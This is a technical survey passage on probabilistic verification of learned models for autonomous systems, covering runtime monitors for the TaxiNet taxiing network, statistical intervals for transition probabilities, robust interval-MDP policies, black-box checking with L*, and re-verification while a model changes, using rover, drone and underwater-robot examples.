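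Watson and colleagues also give a bound for cases where the timing of light changes is not known in advance. For suitable starting conditions, the risk is at most 0.306 in each stretch of 20 steps, whether it is bright or dark. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ, which is 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five, so the bound soon becomes uninformative. They advise against taking the absolute probabilities too literally, because the model of the aircraft is highly simplified.

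### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the data, the system should detect when conditions differ. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general approach. Because nobody labels the images during operation, a monitor can measure a substitute for the network's accuracy, such as how much an input differs from the training data, and trigger a fallback when the difference is too large.

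Engineers can test such a monitor by altering images and counting how many it detects. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that this is easier than testing the network's accuracy on every plausible input. But it does not measure how well the monitor detects the network's errors. The network may be right about an unfamiliar image, which makes the alarm false, or wrong about a familiar one, which raises no alarm.

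The taxiing data show how common the second case can be. The 11,108 photographs define what is familiar, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would accept all of them, including the 3,333 (30%) for which TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong category.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a check aimed more directly at wrong answers. They searched for patterns of neuron activity that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If a photograph produced such a pattern, the system took another photograph, and it stopped trying after a set number of failures. The check accepted 82% of the photographs, and TaxiNet put the heading in the correct category for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all photographs.

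| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Heading in the correct category | 6,935 | 840 |
| Heading in the wrong category | 2,190 | 1,143 |

The check therefore missed 66% of the wrong headings and rejected 11% of the correct ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the check also looked for errors in distance, and an estimate can be in the right category but wrong by more than 5 degrees. Still, the check reduced the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway, so a check can be useful even if it misses most errors.

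The low calculated risk of giving up is less convincing, because the model gives each new photograph an independent 18% chance of rejection. Ten rejections in a row would then happen about once in 30 million tries, but on a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one photograph will probably spoil the next nine.

Some wrong estimates are harmless because the controller would respond the same way to the correct one. In 765 of the dark photographs, the aircraft was left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but TaxiNet estimated that it was on the line and pointing left. The controller turns right for both the actual and the estimated state. In another 621, the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, but TaxiNet again estimated that it was pointing left. That error makes the controller turn right when it should go straight.

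In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues test whole environments instead of single images. They build an interval model of a system from data collected in one environment and calculate a lower bound on its chance of success. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges, in which case the lower bound still applies.

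In the main test of this method, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The calculated probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of journeys in the original environment, and 0.0000 for all ten environments in which the estimates were biased. A threshold of 0.5 would have classified all 14 cases correctly.

This perfect score covers only clear cases. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as different only if the vehicle's success rate there was clearly outside the range calculated from the model. This is a sensible way to answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because it defines a change by its effect on the system. But it left smaller biases unclassified, and the researchers excluded them. In the ten environments that remained, the success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%, a drop that engineers would hardly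 need a statistical test to notice.

The method also needs many journeys in the new environment with the true values known (1,000 in this experiment). It can help engineers decide whether to deploy a system at another airport, but it can't warn a taxiing aircraft that its next photograph will be misleading. A simpler detector may be enough for a change that engineers already know about. For example, a light sensor can detect nightfall, and the measurements from dark photographs show how much the risk rises. Engineers can't make such measurements for a snow-covered taxiway until they have photographs of one.

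## Learning a model from data and verifying against its margins of error

The tables of TaxiNet's errors came from counting, and engineers can estimate the other probabilities in a model the same way. For the rover, they would record each attempt as a triple (s, a, s′), meaning the state, the action and the state that followed. If k of the N attempts at action a in state s led to s′, the estimated probability of that transition is k/N. This treats the attempts as independent samples, so the probabilities must depend only on the current state and action, and must stay the same while the engineers collect the data.

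Such an estimate can easily be too low for a rare event like getting stuck. The engineers therefore need a margin of error for every estimate and a way to verify the system against all values within those margins.

### How many attempts a probability takes

Hoeffding's inequality provides such a margin. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true value lies within

√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

of the estimate k/N. Here γ is the error rate, the chance that the data are so unrepresentative that the interval misses the true value. Statistical model checking uses the same inequality to calculate how many simulated runs it needs.

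At γ = 0.05, 100 attempts give a half-width of 0.136. After two failures in 100 attempts, the probability of getting stuck could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.156. If the probability of no progress is exactly 0.08, the rover's chance of completing ten legs could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Reducing the half-width to 0.01 requires about 18,400 attempts, and at a failure rate of 2% the rover would get stuck in about 370 of them. Even then, the probability of getting stuck could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and the chance of completing the journey anywhere from 72% to 90%.

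Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events because it allows for probabilities near one half, where results vary most. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower, ranging from 0.2% to 7.0% after two failures in 100 attempts. After 24 failures in 1,200 attempts, it ranges from about 1.3% to 3.0%, which gives the engineers the precision they wanted with a fifteenth of the attempts Hoeffding's inequality would need. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use another interval designed for yes/no outcomes for the same reason.

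### From one interval to a whole model

The rover's model has 30 unknown probabilities, for three outcomes at each of ten waypoints. If each interval had a 5% chance of missing the true value, one or two of them would be wrong on average. The usual remedy is to give each interval an error rate of γ/30. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error rates, which is γ.

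| Unknown probabilities | Half-width after 100 attempts | Attempts for a half-width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 18,400 |
| 30 | 0.188 | 35,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 87,500 |

(In their description of this step, Suilen and colleagues divide the half-width by the number of transitions instead of dividing γ. That would wrongly make the intervals narrower as the model grows.)

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loose guarantees of interval methods on large models to the shared error rate. Judging by the table, sharing is the smaller problem, because the number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. The larger problem is that every state and action needs its own attempts. For the rover, 35,500 attempts at each of ten waypoints add up to 355,000.

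The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − γ, every interval contains the true probability, so any lower bound that holds for all values in the intervals also holds for the real system. The guarantee covers all policies at once, so the engineers can choose a policy after studying the data.

Such a guarantee contains two probabilities. In "with 95% confidence, the rover has at least a 72% chance of arriving", the 72% is the lower bound on the chance that the rover completes a journey. The 95% means that if the engineers repeated the data collection many times, at most 5% of the resulting models would exclude the true one.

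### Choosing an action when the probabilities are uncertain

An interval MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP, but it gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. Any set of probabilities within these bounds that adds up to 1 is possible. A robust policy is one that does best when the probabilities are as bad for it as the intervals permit. To find it, a program solves

V(s) = max over actions a of min over permitted probabilities μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′),

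where V(s) is the worst-case probability of reaching the target from s, and V is 1 at the target. Robust value iteration solves this equation by repeated rounds, like ordinary value iteration, but each round includes an extra minimisation.

The minimisation is simple for intervals. Suppose an attempt advances the rover with probability 0.85 to 0.95, makes no progress with probability 0.04 to 0.12 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.01 to 0.03. The program starts with the three lower bounds, which add up to 0.90, leaving 0.10 to distribute. It adds as much as possible to the worst outcome, which raises "stuck" to 0.03. The remaining 0.08 goes to the next worst, which raises "no progress" to 0.12. The worst case is therefore 0.85 for advancing, 0.12 for no progress and 0.03 for getting stuck.

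A robust policy may differ from the one that looks best on the estimates. Suppose the engineers have tried careful driving much less often than normal driving, so the interval for getting stuck is wider for careful driving. The probabilities of no progress are again exact, at 0.08 for normal driving and 0.495 for careful driving.

| | Normal driving | Careful driving |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of getting stuck | 0.02 | 0.005 |
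| Interval | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.02 |
| Chance of arriving, from the estimates | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Chance of arriving, worst case | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chance of arriving, best case | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The robust policy is to drive normally, because the engineers have measured normal driving better and can guarantee more for it. Careful driving may well be the better choice, but they would need to try it more often to find out.

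Suilen and colleagues handle this with two policies, one optimistic and one robust. While collecting data, their program follows the optimistic policy, which is the best one if the probabilities are as favourable as the intervals allow. For the rover, that means driving carefully, which produces the missing data. Whenever the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, the program recalculates the intervals and both policies. The engineers can stop at any time and deploy the latest robust policy with its guarantee. Exploring this way is sensible in a simulator, but a real rover would take risks wherever the engineers knew least.

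In Suilen and colleagues' experiments on standard benchmarks, policies computed from single estimates often did worse in the true model than the learned model predicted. Predictions based on intervals were generally cautious. One of their methods can also widen an interval when new data contradict it, which is useful if the environment changes.

### Transitions with a common cause

Separate intervals waste information if several transitions depend on the same thing. If all ten legs cross the same kind of sand, the engineers can pool the attempts and estimate one set of probabilities from ten times as much data.

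*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends this to probabilities that are related but unequal. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the engineers know the weights v₁ and v₂ for each position but not the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂. If data from two positions show that θ₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and θ₂ between 0.6 and 0.7, then the probability at a third position where both weights are one half must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there.

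Finding the best policy against all these linked constraints is too hard in general, so the program calculates the lowest and highest values each formula can take while still fitting all the data. It then runs ordinary robust value iteration with these tighter intervals.

Using the shared parameters can narrow the bounds greatly. In a benchmark version of the Mars rover with 191,868 states, the researchers simulated 100,000 journeys and calculated bounds on the best policy's chance of success at 99.9% confidence. When they only pooled identical transitions, the bounds were 0 and 0.797. Using the shared parameters narrowed them to 0.488 and 0.515, and took 115 seconds instead of 92.

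These bounds depend on the formulas being right. In the benchmark they were, because the researchers used them to generate the data. The method partly checks the formulas. If no parameter values fit all the intervals, the formulas are probably wrong, since correct formulas would give this result with probability at most 0.1%. However, wrong formulas may still fit the data, especially when there are few data and the intervals are wide.

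Independence between parts of a system also helps, because it leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes each state by several variables and separately learns how each one changes. If a rover has 20 components that fail independently, engineers need to estimate 20 failure rates rather than a separate set of probabilities for each of about a million combinations of working and broken components.

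### Certifying a drone for weather it has not met

So far, the unknown probabilities have belonged to a single environment. But a drone flies in different weather each day, and the model's probabilities change with the weather. *Certifiably Robust Policies* deals with uncertainty about both the probabilities on a given day and the weather the drone will encounter.

In the main example, a simulated drone had to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle. The researchers drew 600 environments at random and used half for training and half for certification. They then proceeded as follows:

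1. In each training environment, they learned an interval model from simulated flights. They merged the 300 models by keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each transition, and computed a robust policy. (They also tried reinforcement learning for this step, since the certification works for a policy from any source.)
2. In each of the other 300 environments, they learned a new interval model with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and calculated the policy's worst-case chance of success.
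3. They took the lowest of these 300 results, 0.71, as the guaranteed level.
4. They calculated an upper bound on the probability that a new environment would fall below that level.

The last step relies on the fact that if 1.5% of all environments were worse than a certain level, 300 random draws would miss them all only about 1% of the time. With exact results for each sampled environment, the researchers could have claimed with 99% confidence that the risk was at most 1.5%. Their bound was 2.7% because they had to allow for a few of the 300 interval models being wrong.

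Both parts of the guarantee held. The policy's true chance of success in the worst of the sampled environments was 0.711, just above the certified 0.71. This chance fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. Engineers can get a higher guaranteed level by ignoring the worst few sampled environments, but they accept more risk that the policy will fall below that level in a new one. Ignoring ten raised the bound on this risk to 7.5% and the observed rate to 5.7%.

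This precision required up to a million simulated flights in each environment, or as many as 600 million in all, which would be impossible with a real drone. The 300 environments must also be a random sample of those the drone will fly in. For example, data from 300 summer days would not support any claim about winter, however many flights the engineers recorded each day.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* bases its guarantee directly on observed runs of the policy instead of on an interval model. It needs no list of states, so it also works for continuous motion. In a grid navigation task, its bounds stayed close to the observed results as the grid grew, while those of Schnitzer and colleagues became much more conservative. However, engineers can use a learned model to evaluate untried policies.

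### When the list of possible transitions is wrong

Interval methods usually assume that the engineers already know every state and which transitions are possible, so the data are needed only to estimate how likely each transition is. Suilen and colleagues state this as their first assumption.

One reason to make the assumption is that it can change the answer completely. Suppose a leg carries no risk of getting stuck, but the rover has failed to complete it in five attempts. The interval for advancing starts at 0, so in the worst case the rover never completes the leg. If the engineers know that the leg is passable, they can replace the 0 with any positive number, however small. The worst-case probability that the rover eventually completes the leg then rises from 0 to 1.

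A rover only has to make a transition once to show that it is possible, but no amount of data can show that a transition is impossible. If the rover has never slid from waypoint 5 back to waypoint 4 in 1,000 attempts, the probability of a slide could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Engineers who leave the slide out of the model in effect set its probability to zero. If the slide can happen, the true model then lies outside the intervals, and the claimed 95% confidence is false however much data they collect.

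A cautious engineer could add an outcome called "anything else" to every attempt, with a probability of up to 0.3%, and treat it as getting stuck. With the original estimates for normal driving, this would lower the rover's chance of arriving from 0.80 to 0.78. The reduction is small, but the added outcome covers only unknown events that show up as something new in the record, so it would miss a bent wheel that the recorded state leaves out.

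Another approach needs no list of states. Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, train a neural network to predict how the surroundings respond to a vehicle. For a lane-keeping robot, the network takes the distance from the centre of the lane and the steering angle, and predicts the next distance. It can be trained on a driving log of less than 30 seconds, and engineers can then use it to simulate as many journeys as they like. But the method gives no margin of error for the predictions, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. An error of one millimetre per step, always in the same direction, adds up to ten centimetres after 100 steps. Shin and colleagues use training methods that reduce this accumulation but do not bound it.

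### Learning the states themselves

For some systems, a program can work out the states and transitions by experiment. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite automaton by asking two kinds of query:

- A membership query asks whether the system accepts a particular sequence of inputs.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ.

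Suppose a rover's drill controller has two commands, "arm" and "drill". It accepts "drill" only after two "arm" commands, and after drilling it has to be armed twice again. The learning program, which isn't given these rules, resets the controller and finds that "arm" works and "drill" doesn't. The same is true after one "arm", so the program proposes a hypothesis with one state, in which "arm" always works and "drill" never does.

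An equivalence query then returns the counterexample "arm, arm, drill", which the real controller accepts. From this the program derives a new experiment, "arm, drill". The experiment fails from the start but succeeds after one "arm", so the controller must be in a different state after that command. After two "arm" commands, "drill" works immediately, so this is a third state. The new hypothesis has three states and is correct.

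The program can answer a membership query by trying the sequence on the real system. Equivalence queries are harder, because they need somebody who already knows the answer. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, replace that person with a model checker and a series of tests:

1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A model checker searches the hypothesis for a violation of the requirement.
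3. If it finds one, the program tries the same inputs on the real system. If the real system also violates the requirement, the program has found a bug. Otherwise the sequence is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* uses it to make a better one.
4. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, the program tests whether the real system behaves like the hypothesis. Any difference goes back to L*.

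The program can therefore find a bug long before it has learned the whole system. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 77 models of network protocols and industrial controllers with 310 known requirement violations. Over 50 repetitions, the method found 304 of these violations at least once, and an average run found 278. Where learning the full model was feasible, finding a bug took on average 3% of the queries needed for full learning. An earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), describes a controller with 3,966 states. Hypotheses with about 29 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 requirements.

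### Why testing cannot confirm a hypothesis

Black-box checking helps much less when there is no bug to find. For systems that met at least one of their requirements, it needed on average 92% as many queries as full learning, because the program has to keep looking for differences.

Testing cannot guarantee that every difference between the hypothesis and the real system has been found, because for any finite set of tests, some larger system passes them all and still differs from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis for the drill controller has passed every test so far, and the longest test had 1,000 inputs. A controller with a fault that appears only at the 1,001st input would have passed the same tests.

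A limit on the number of states makes the question answerable, but often only with an impractical number of tests. Peled and colleagues show this with a combination lock, an automaton that advances one state for each correct input and returns to the start after a wrong one. With n states and p possible inputs, only one sequence of n − 1 inputs opens it. A tester who leaves out any of the pⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations can't rule out that the missing one leads to a fault. With ten inputs and eight states, there are ten million combinations.

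The cost depends mainly on the gap between the hypothesis and the limit. If the hypothesis has l states and the real system has at most n, the standard test takes time proportional to

l² · n · pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹.

For the drill controller, with three states and two commands, this expression equals 54 if the engineers know that the real controller has at most three states. If they know only that it has at most 23 states, the expression equals about 434 million.

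For liveness properties, even confirming a bug requires an upper limit on the system's number of states. Suppose the model checker finds a loop in the learned model that never reaches the goal. If the real system can repeat the loop more times than it has states, two repetitions must have started in the same state, so the system can repeat the loop forever. Without a limit, 1,000 repetitions show only that the system either has the fault or has more than 1,000 states.

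Peled and colleagues point out that combination locks are extreme cases. In almost all automata with randomly chosen transitions, a program can find an existing error quickly. But engineers do not choose transitions at random, and counters, passwords and multi-step handshakes all behave somewhat like combination locks.

Pellen and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem because the systems under test were simulations of models that researchers already had. The program could compare each hypothesis with the true model and stop testing once they matched. Testers of a real system have no true model to compare against, so they must decide when to stop. Real systems are also slower. Learning one model of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, took two days on the real software and about 40 seconds in simulation.

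Black-box checking in this form also requires a system that always responds the same way and can always be reset. Those conditions suit a drill controller better than a rover on sand, where the same command can have three outcomes and a stuck rover cannot return to the start. Other researchers have adapted L* to MDPs, but Suilen and colleagues note that these versions make strong assumptions about the structure and produce single estimates of the probabilities, without intervals.

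## Verifying again while the model keeps changing

Verifying a learned model once, before deployment, is enough only if conditions stay as they were when engineers collected the data. Conditions often change, as when dust settles on a rover's route or its wheels wear down, and the proof still applies only to the old model. A system in changing conditions has to keep learning while it operates and repeat the verification whenever its model changes.

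### Observe, update, verify, reconfigure

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, argued that checking software before deployment is not enough if the software later changes its own behaviour. It also has to check those changes while it runs. The process is a loop:

1. Observe what the system and its surroundings do.
2. Update the probabilities or rates in the model.
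3. Run a probabilistic model checker on the updated model.
4. If a requirement fails, look for another plan that meets it, and switch.

Suppose the rover must have at least a 75% chance of reaching its goal. With a 2% chance of getting stuck on each attempt, normal driving gives 80%, so the rover drives normally. If new observations raise that estimate to 3%, the model checker returns 72% for normal driving. The rover then switches to careful driving, which is slower but gives 91%.

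Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009) presented an early version of the loop in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, applying PRISM to IT systems whose components they could model as Markov chains. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, also used model checking during operation, for software whose environment changes unpredictably. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) proposed that the whole field work this way, replacing "design, verify, and deploy" with "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design."

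Later work has developed individual steps. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) combines verification with inferring external parameters, and *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) uses observations of a whole system to improve the second step. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tool, Lotus@Runtime, that updates each transition's probability during operation and sends a notification when the updated model violates a reachability requirement.

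*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) applies the full loop to plans written by a language model. Each plan is a list of rules that limits which actions the system may take. Before each episode, a program builds a model from the observed parameters and blocks every action that the plan does not allow. PRISM then calculates lower and upper bounds on the worst case for each requirement, and the program accepts the plan only if the less favourable bound satisfies each requirement. The program checks the current plan first and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it checks the other plans in its library and picks the one that passes by the widest margin, or requests a new plan if none pass.

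The two bounds account for the approximation error in value iteration, but not for errors in the observed parameters, which continuous learning can produce in several ways.

### Old data describe old ground

Suppose a fleet of rovers has made 10,000 attempts at normal driving, with a true probability of 0.02 of getting stuck on each attempt. Rovers got stuck 200 times, and recovery crews freed them every time. Then dust covers the ground and raises the probability to 0.05. In the next 1,000 attempts, rovers get stuck 50 times.

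A program that pools all the data counts 250 failures in 11,000 attempts and estimates the probability of failure at 0.023. The 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0.010 to 0.036, which excludes the true value. If the probability of no progress is still 0.08, the worst case in this interval, 0.036, gives a rover a 67% chance of completing ten legs. Its true chance is 57%, ten percentage points below the supposed minimum.

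The interval is a sound estimate of the average probability over all 11,000 attempts, but the next attempt depends on the ground as it is now. Collecting more data corrects the error very slowly. If rovers kept getting stuck in exactly 5% of attempts, they would need about 38,800 attempts in the dust before the interval included 0.05, and would get stuck about 1,940 times.

The program could instead use only the latest 1,000 attempts. After the change, the interval would run from 0.007 to 0.093, which includes the true value. But discarding older attempts keeps the intervals wide even when nothing has changed. On clean ground, with 20 failures in the latest 1,000 attempts, the upper limit would be 0.063 and the guaranteed chance of arriving would be only 49%, although the true chance is 80%. A longer window would improve this guarantee, but data from the old ground would affect the estimate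 for longer after a change.

Zhao and colleagues mention another option for rates that vary, which is to test for a change and recalibrate after finding one. If the program compares a probability of 0.05 with one of 0.02 after each attempt, it needs roughly 300 attempts in the dust to reach odds of 99 to 1, and about 15 rovers get stuck in the meantime. A rise from 0.02 to 0.025 would take nearly 8,000 attempts to detect. Dust that builds up gradually is harder still to handle, because there is no single moment after which all the data can be used to recalibrate.

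Repeated checks reduce overall confidence even when nothing changes, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true value. Engineers can divide the allowed error rate among the checks, as they do among transitions, for instance by giving half to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on. With this split, the twentieth interval is more than twice as wide as a single 95% interval from the same data.

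### Intervals that can widen again

Suilen and colleagues use a different kind of interval, which puts more weight on new data when they contradict the old. The program stores a range for each probability, from p to q, and two strengths, a and b, where a is the smaller. The strengths state how many past attempts the range is worth, at least and at most. If an outcome then occurs k times in N new attempts, the program updates the range as follows:

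- The new lower bound is (b·p + k)/(b + N) if k/N is at least p, and (a·p + k)/(a + N) if it is less.
- The new upper bound is (b·q + k)/(b + N) if k/N is at most q, and (a·q + k)/(a + N) if it is more.

The intervals are called linearly updating because each new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency. If the frequency lies within the range, both bounds use the larger strength and the range narrows. If it lies outside, the nearer bound uses the smaller strength and moves a long way towards the new data, while the farther bound moves only a little. Both strengths then increase by N.

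Suppose the range for getting stuck is 0.015 to 0.025, with strengths of 100 and 1,000, and 100 new attempts come in.

| Rovers stuck in 100 new attempts | New range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (agrees with the range) | 0.0155 to 0.0245 | 0.009 |
| 5 (conflicts with the range) | 0.0182 to 0.0375 | 0.019 |

(As Suilen and colleagues print the rule, a conflict in one outcome changes the strength used for every outcome of the action. With only the outcomes "stuck" and "not stuck", the second row would then be 0.0325 to 0.0375, which is narrower than the original range. Checking each bound separately, as above, produces the widening they describe.)

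This rule alone does not solve the dust problem, because the strengths grow with every attempt. After 10,000 more attempts they would be 10,100 and 11,000, and five failures in the next 100 would raise an upper bound of 0.025 only to 0.0252. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths for changing environments. With caps of 100 on the smaller strength and 1,000 on the larger, and five rovers stuck in every 100 attempts, the range after 1,000 attempts in the dust is 0.037 to just under 0.050, compared with 0.010 to 0.036 for the pooled interval.

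Because of the maximum, the range also never settles. Even on clean ground, five or more rovers get stuck by chance in about one of every twenty batches of 100, and the program then reacts as if the ground had changed. A low maximum lets the program adapt quickly, but it also makes these false alarms more likely.

Suilen and colleagues tested the method on a chain of 30 states. In each state, one action moves the system forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third has an even chance of either result. The aim is to reach the end in as few steps as possible, which takes about 69 steps on average with the best action. After between 100 and 100,000 journeys, the researchers swapped the probabilities, so that the best action became the worst. A system that kept choosing the same action would now need more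 than 10³⁷ steps.

Only the linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster when the limit on the strength of old data was lower. Single estimates and UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, did not find it both times, although the researchers limited the strength of old data for these methods too. They left out intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality because such guarantees "lose all meaning" once the probabilities change.

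In exchange, the method gives up the confidence level, so it cannot support a statement such as "all the intervals are right with 95% probability". With the settings from the experiments, which start from almost no knowledge and strengths of 5 and 10, 200 failures in a single batch of 10,000 attempts would produce a range of 0.0200 to 0.0210. Chance alone makes the count vary by more than that, and such a range would contain a true probability of 0.02 only about a quarter of the time. The ranges eventually converge on the true probabilities if these stay fixed and the strengths may grow, but a maximum strength removes that guarantee. Engineers therefore have to rely on results like those for the chain, which are evidence that the method adapts well but do not bound the risk for a particular rover.

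### The system's choices decide its data

A system in operation learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose loose gravel makes careful driving risky for a week, and the rover switches to normal driving. Once the gravel is gone, careful driving is the better choice again, but the rover no longer drives carefully, so it collects no data that would correct its estimate of the risk.

If an estimate makes an action look too safe, the rover takes the action, gets stuck more often than expected and corrects the estimate. If an estimate makes an action look too dangerous, the rover avoids the action and may never discover the error. Backup plans have a similar problem. The system seldom uses its backup, so its data on the backup are among the oldest it has, yet it needs them most when conditions have just changed.

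The usual remedy is to try other actions now and then. In one version of the experiments by Suilen and colleagues, the system took the best-looking action with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose one of the others at random. They found that the system needed this randomness to adapt, especially on the chain.

Such trials can slow a system down considerably. On the chain, each random choice is likely to send the system back to the start. With the 0.8 rule, its chance of moving forward falls from 0.95 to 0.815 per step, and the average journey grows from 69 steps to about 2,000. A rover may also be required to avoid actions that are too dangerous according to its model, and it may then be unable to keep its knowledge up to date without giving up its safety guarantee.

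### Disasters that leave no data

Engineers cannot estimate the rate of a disaster by counting if it has never happened. After 1,000 hours without one, the estimated rate would be zero, and under a model with that rate, the system could take any risk. They also cannot wait for data, because the first disaster they observe might destroy the machine.

Zhao and colleagues combine the time without a disaster with a small amount of expert opinion. Let t be the hours of operation so far and λ the unknown disaster rate. For a given λ, the probability of no disaster in that time is l(λ) = e^(−λt). The experts only have to give the probability θᵢ that λ lies between εᵢ₋₁ and εᵢ, for each of a few such ranges. Ordinary Bayesian learning would require a complete prior, a probability distribution describing what the engineers believed about λ beforehand.

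Many different priors agree with such a statement, and each leads to a different average estimate of λ after t quiet hours. The method calculates the limits of these estimates:

- highest: max of Σ λᵢ·l(λᵢ)·θᵢ / Σ l(λᵢ)·θᵢ, where the program chooses one value λᵢ from each range;
- lowest: min of Σ [εᵢ·l(εᵢ)·(1 − xᵢ) + εᵢ₋₁·l(εᵢ₋₁)·xᵢ]·θᵢ / Σ [l(εᵢ)·(1 − xᵢ) + l(εᵢ₋₁)·xᵢ]·θᵢ, where the program chooses each xᵢ between 0 and 1.

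The estimate is highest when the prior puts all of each range's probability at a single point, and lowest when it splits that probability between the two ends of the range.

Suppose the experts are 90% sure (θ = 0.9) that the rate is at most ε = 0.01 disasters per hour and have no opinion beyond that. The lowest estimate is then always zero. Zhao and colleagues derive a simple upper limit for the highest estimate, which is ε + (1 − θ)·e^(εt − 1)/(θt) until t reaches 1/ε (100 hours here) and ε/θ from then on.

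| Hours without a disaster | Upper limit on the estimated rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.0111 |
| 10,000 | 0.0111 |

The early hours help a lot, but experience beyond 100 hours does not change this limit. Even the exact calculation cannot give a limit below 0.01, because the experts' statement allows a rate of exactly 0.01. With ordinary statistics, 10,000 hours without an event would put the rate below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The method gives up that improvement to avoid depending on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

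The estimated range may not contain the true rate, although Zhao and colleagues write that it does. The range covers the average estimates that different priors would produce, not every rate that remains possible. In the example, the experts left a 10% chance that the rate was above 0.01. If the rate is 0.02, the robot still has a 14% chance of surviving the first 100 hours, and if it does, the upper end of the range is 0.0111, which is below the true rate.

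### An underwater robot that re-checks its plans

Zhao and colleagues tested this estimator on a simulated robot that inspects the chains mooring floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth covers a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a failure, the robot can try again or skip the chain, which may require another mission.

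The robot has six chains to visit, and a plan states which of the remaining ones it will clean if they need it. Under every plan, the probability of catastrophic damage must be at most 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed what is left in the battery. The robot chooses a plan that meets both requirements and cleans the most chains.

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain. The robot learns the rates of damage and of successful cleaning with the estimator for events not yet observed, since it can complete the cleaning of any one chain only once. It can observe failed attempts repeatedly, so it learns their rate with a different formula. Engineers supply a range for the rate, from r to R, and a range for how many hours of observation this knowledge is worth, from a to b. After n failures in t hours, the new range has these limits:

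- lower: (b·r + n)/(b + t) if n/t is at least r, and (a·r + n)/(a + t) otherwise;
- upper: (a·R + n)/(a + t) if n/t is at least R, and (b·R + n)/(b + t) otherwise.

This is the rule for linearly updating intervals, with hours in place of attempts. PRISM-PSY, a model checker that accepts ranges of rates, then calculates ranges for each plan's energy use and probability of damage.

At the third chain, the robot had four chains left. It considered only plans that included the current chain, so it had eight plans to check.

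| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans that met both requirements | Plan chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 8 | Clean all four chains | Failed |
| Second | 7 | Skip one later chain | Failed |
| Third | 5 | Skip a different later chain | Cleaned |

Each failure used energy and lowered the estimated rate of successful cleaning, which increased the robot's expected time at the chain and its risk of damage. In another run, the plan met the 5% limit for three attempts but broke it on the fourth. No other plan was acceptable, so the robot moved on to the next chain. The calculated ranges widened with each failure, which is sensible when the jet keeps failing to clean the chain.

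The loop worked as intended, but if each check covers only the rest of the mission, the 5% limit doesn't cap the risk of the whole mission. Suppose every chain the robot cleans carries a 2.5% risk of damage. At the start, a plan to clean two chains has a risk of just under 5% and passes. Once the first chain is clean, the robot can add a third to its plan and pass again. It can clean all six this way without failing a check, and its total risk is 14%. To keep the whole mission below 5%, the robot would have to subtract the risk it has already taken from the limit at each check.

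### States that the model lacks

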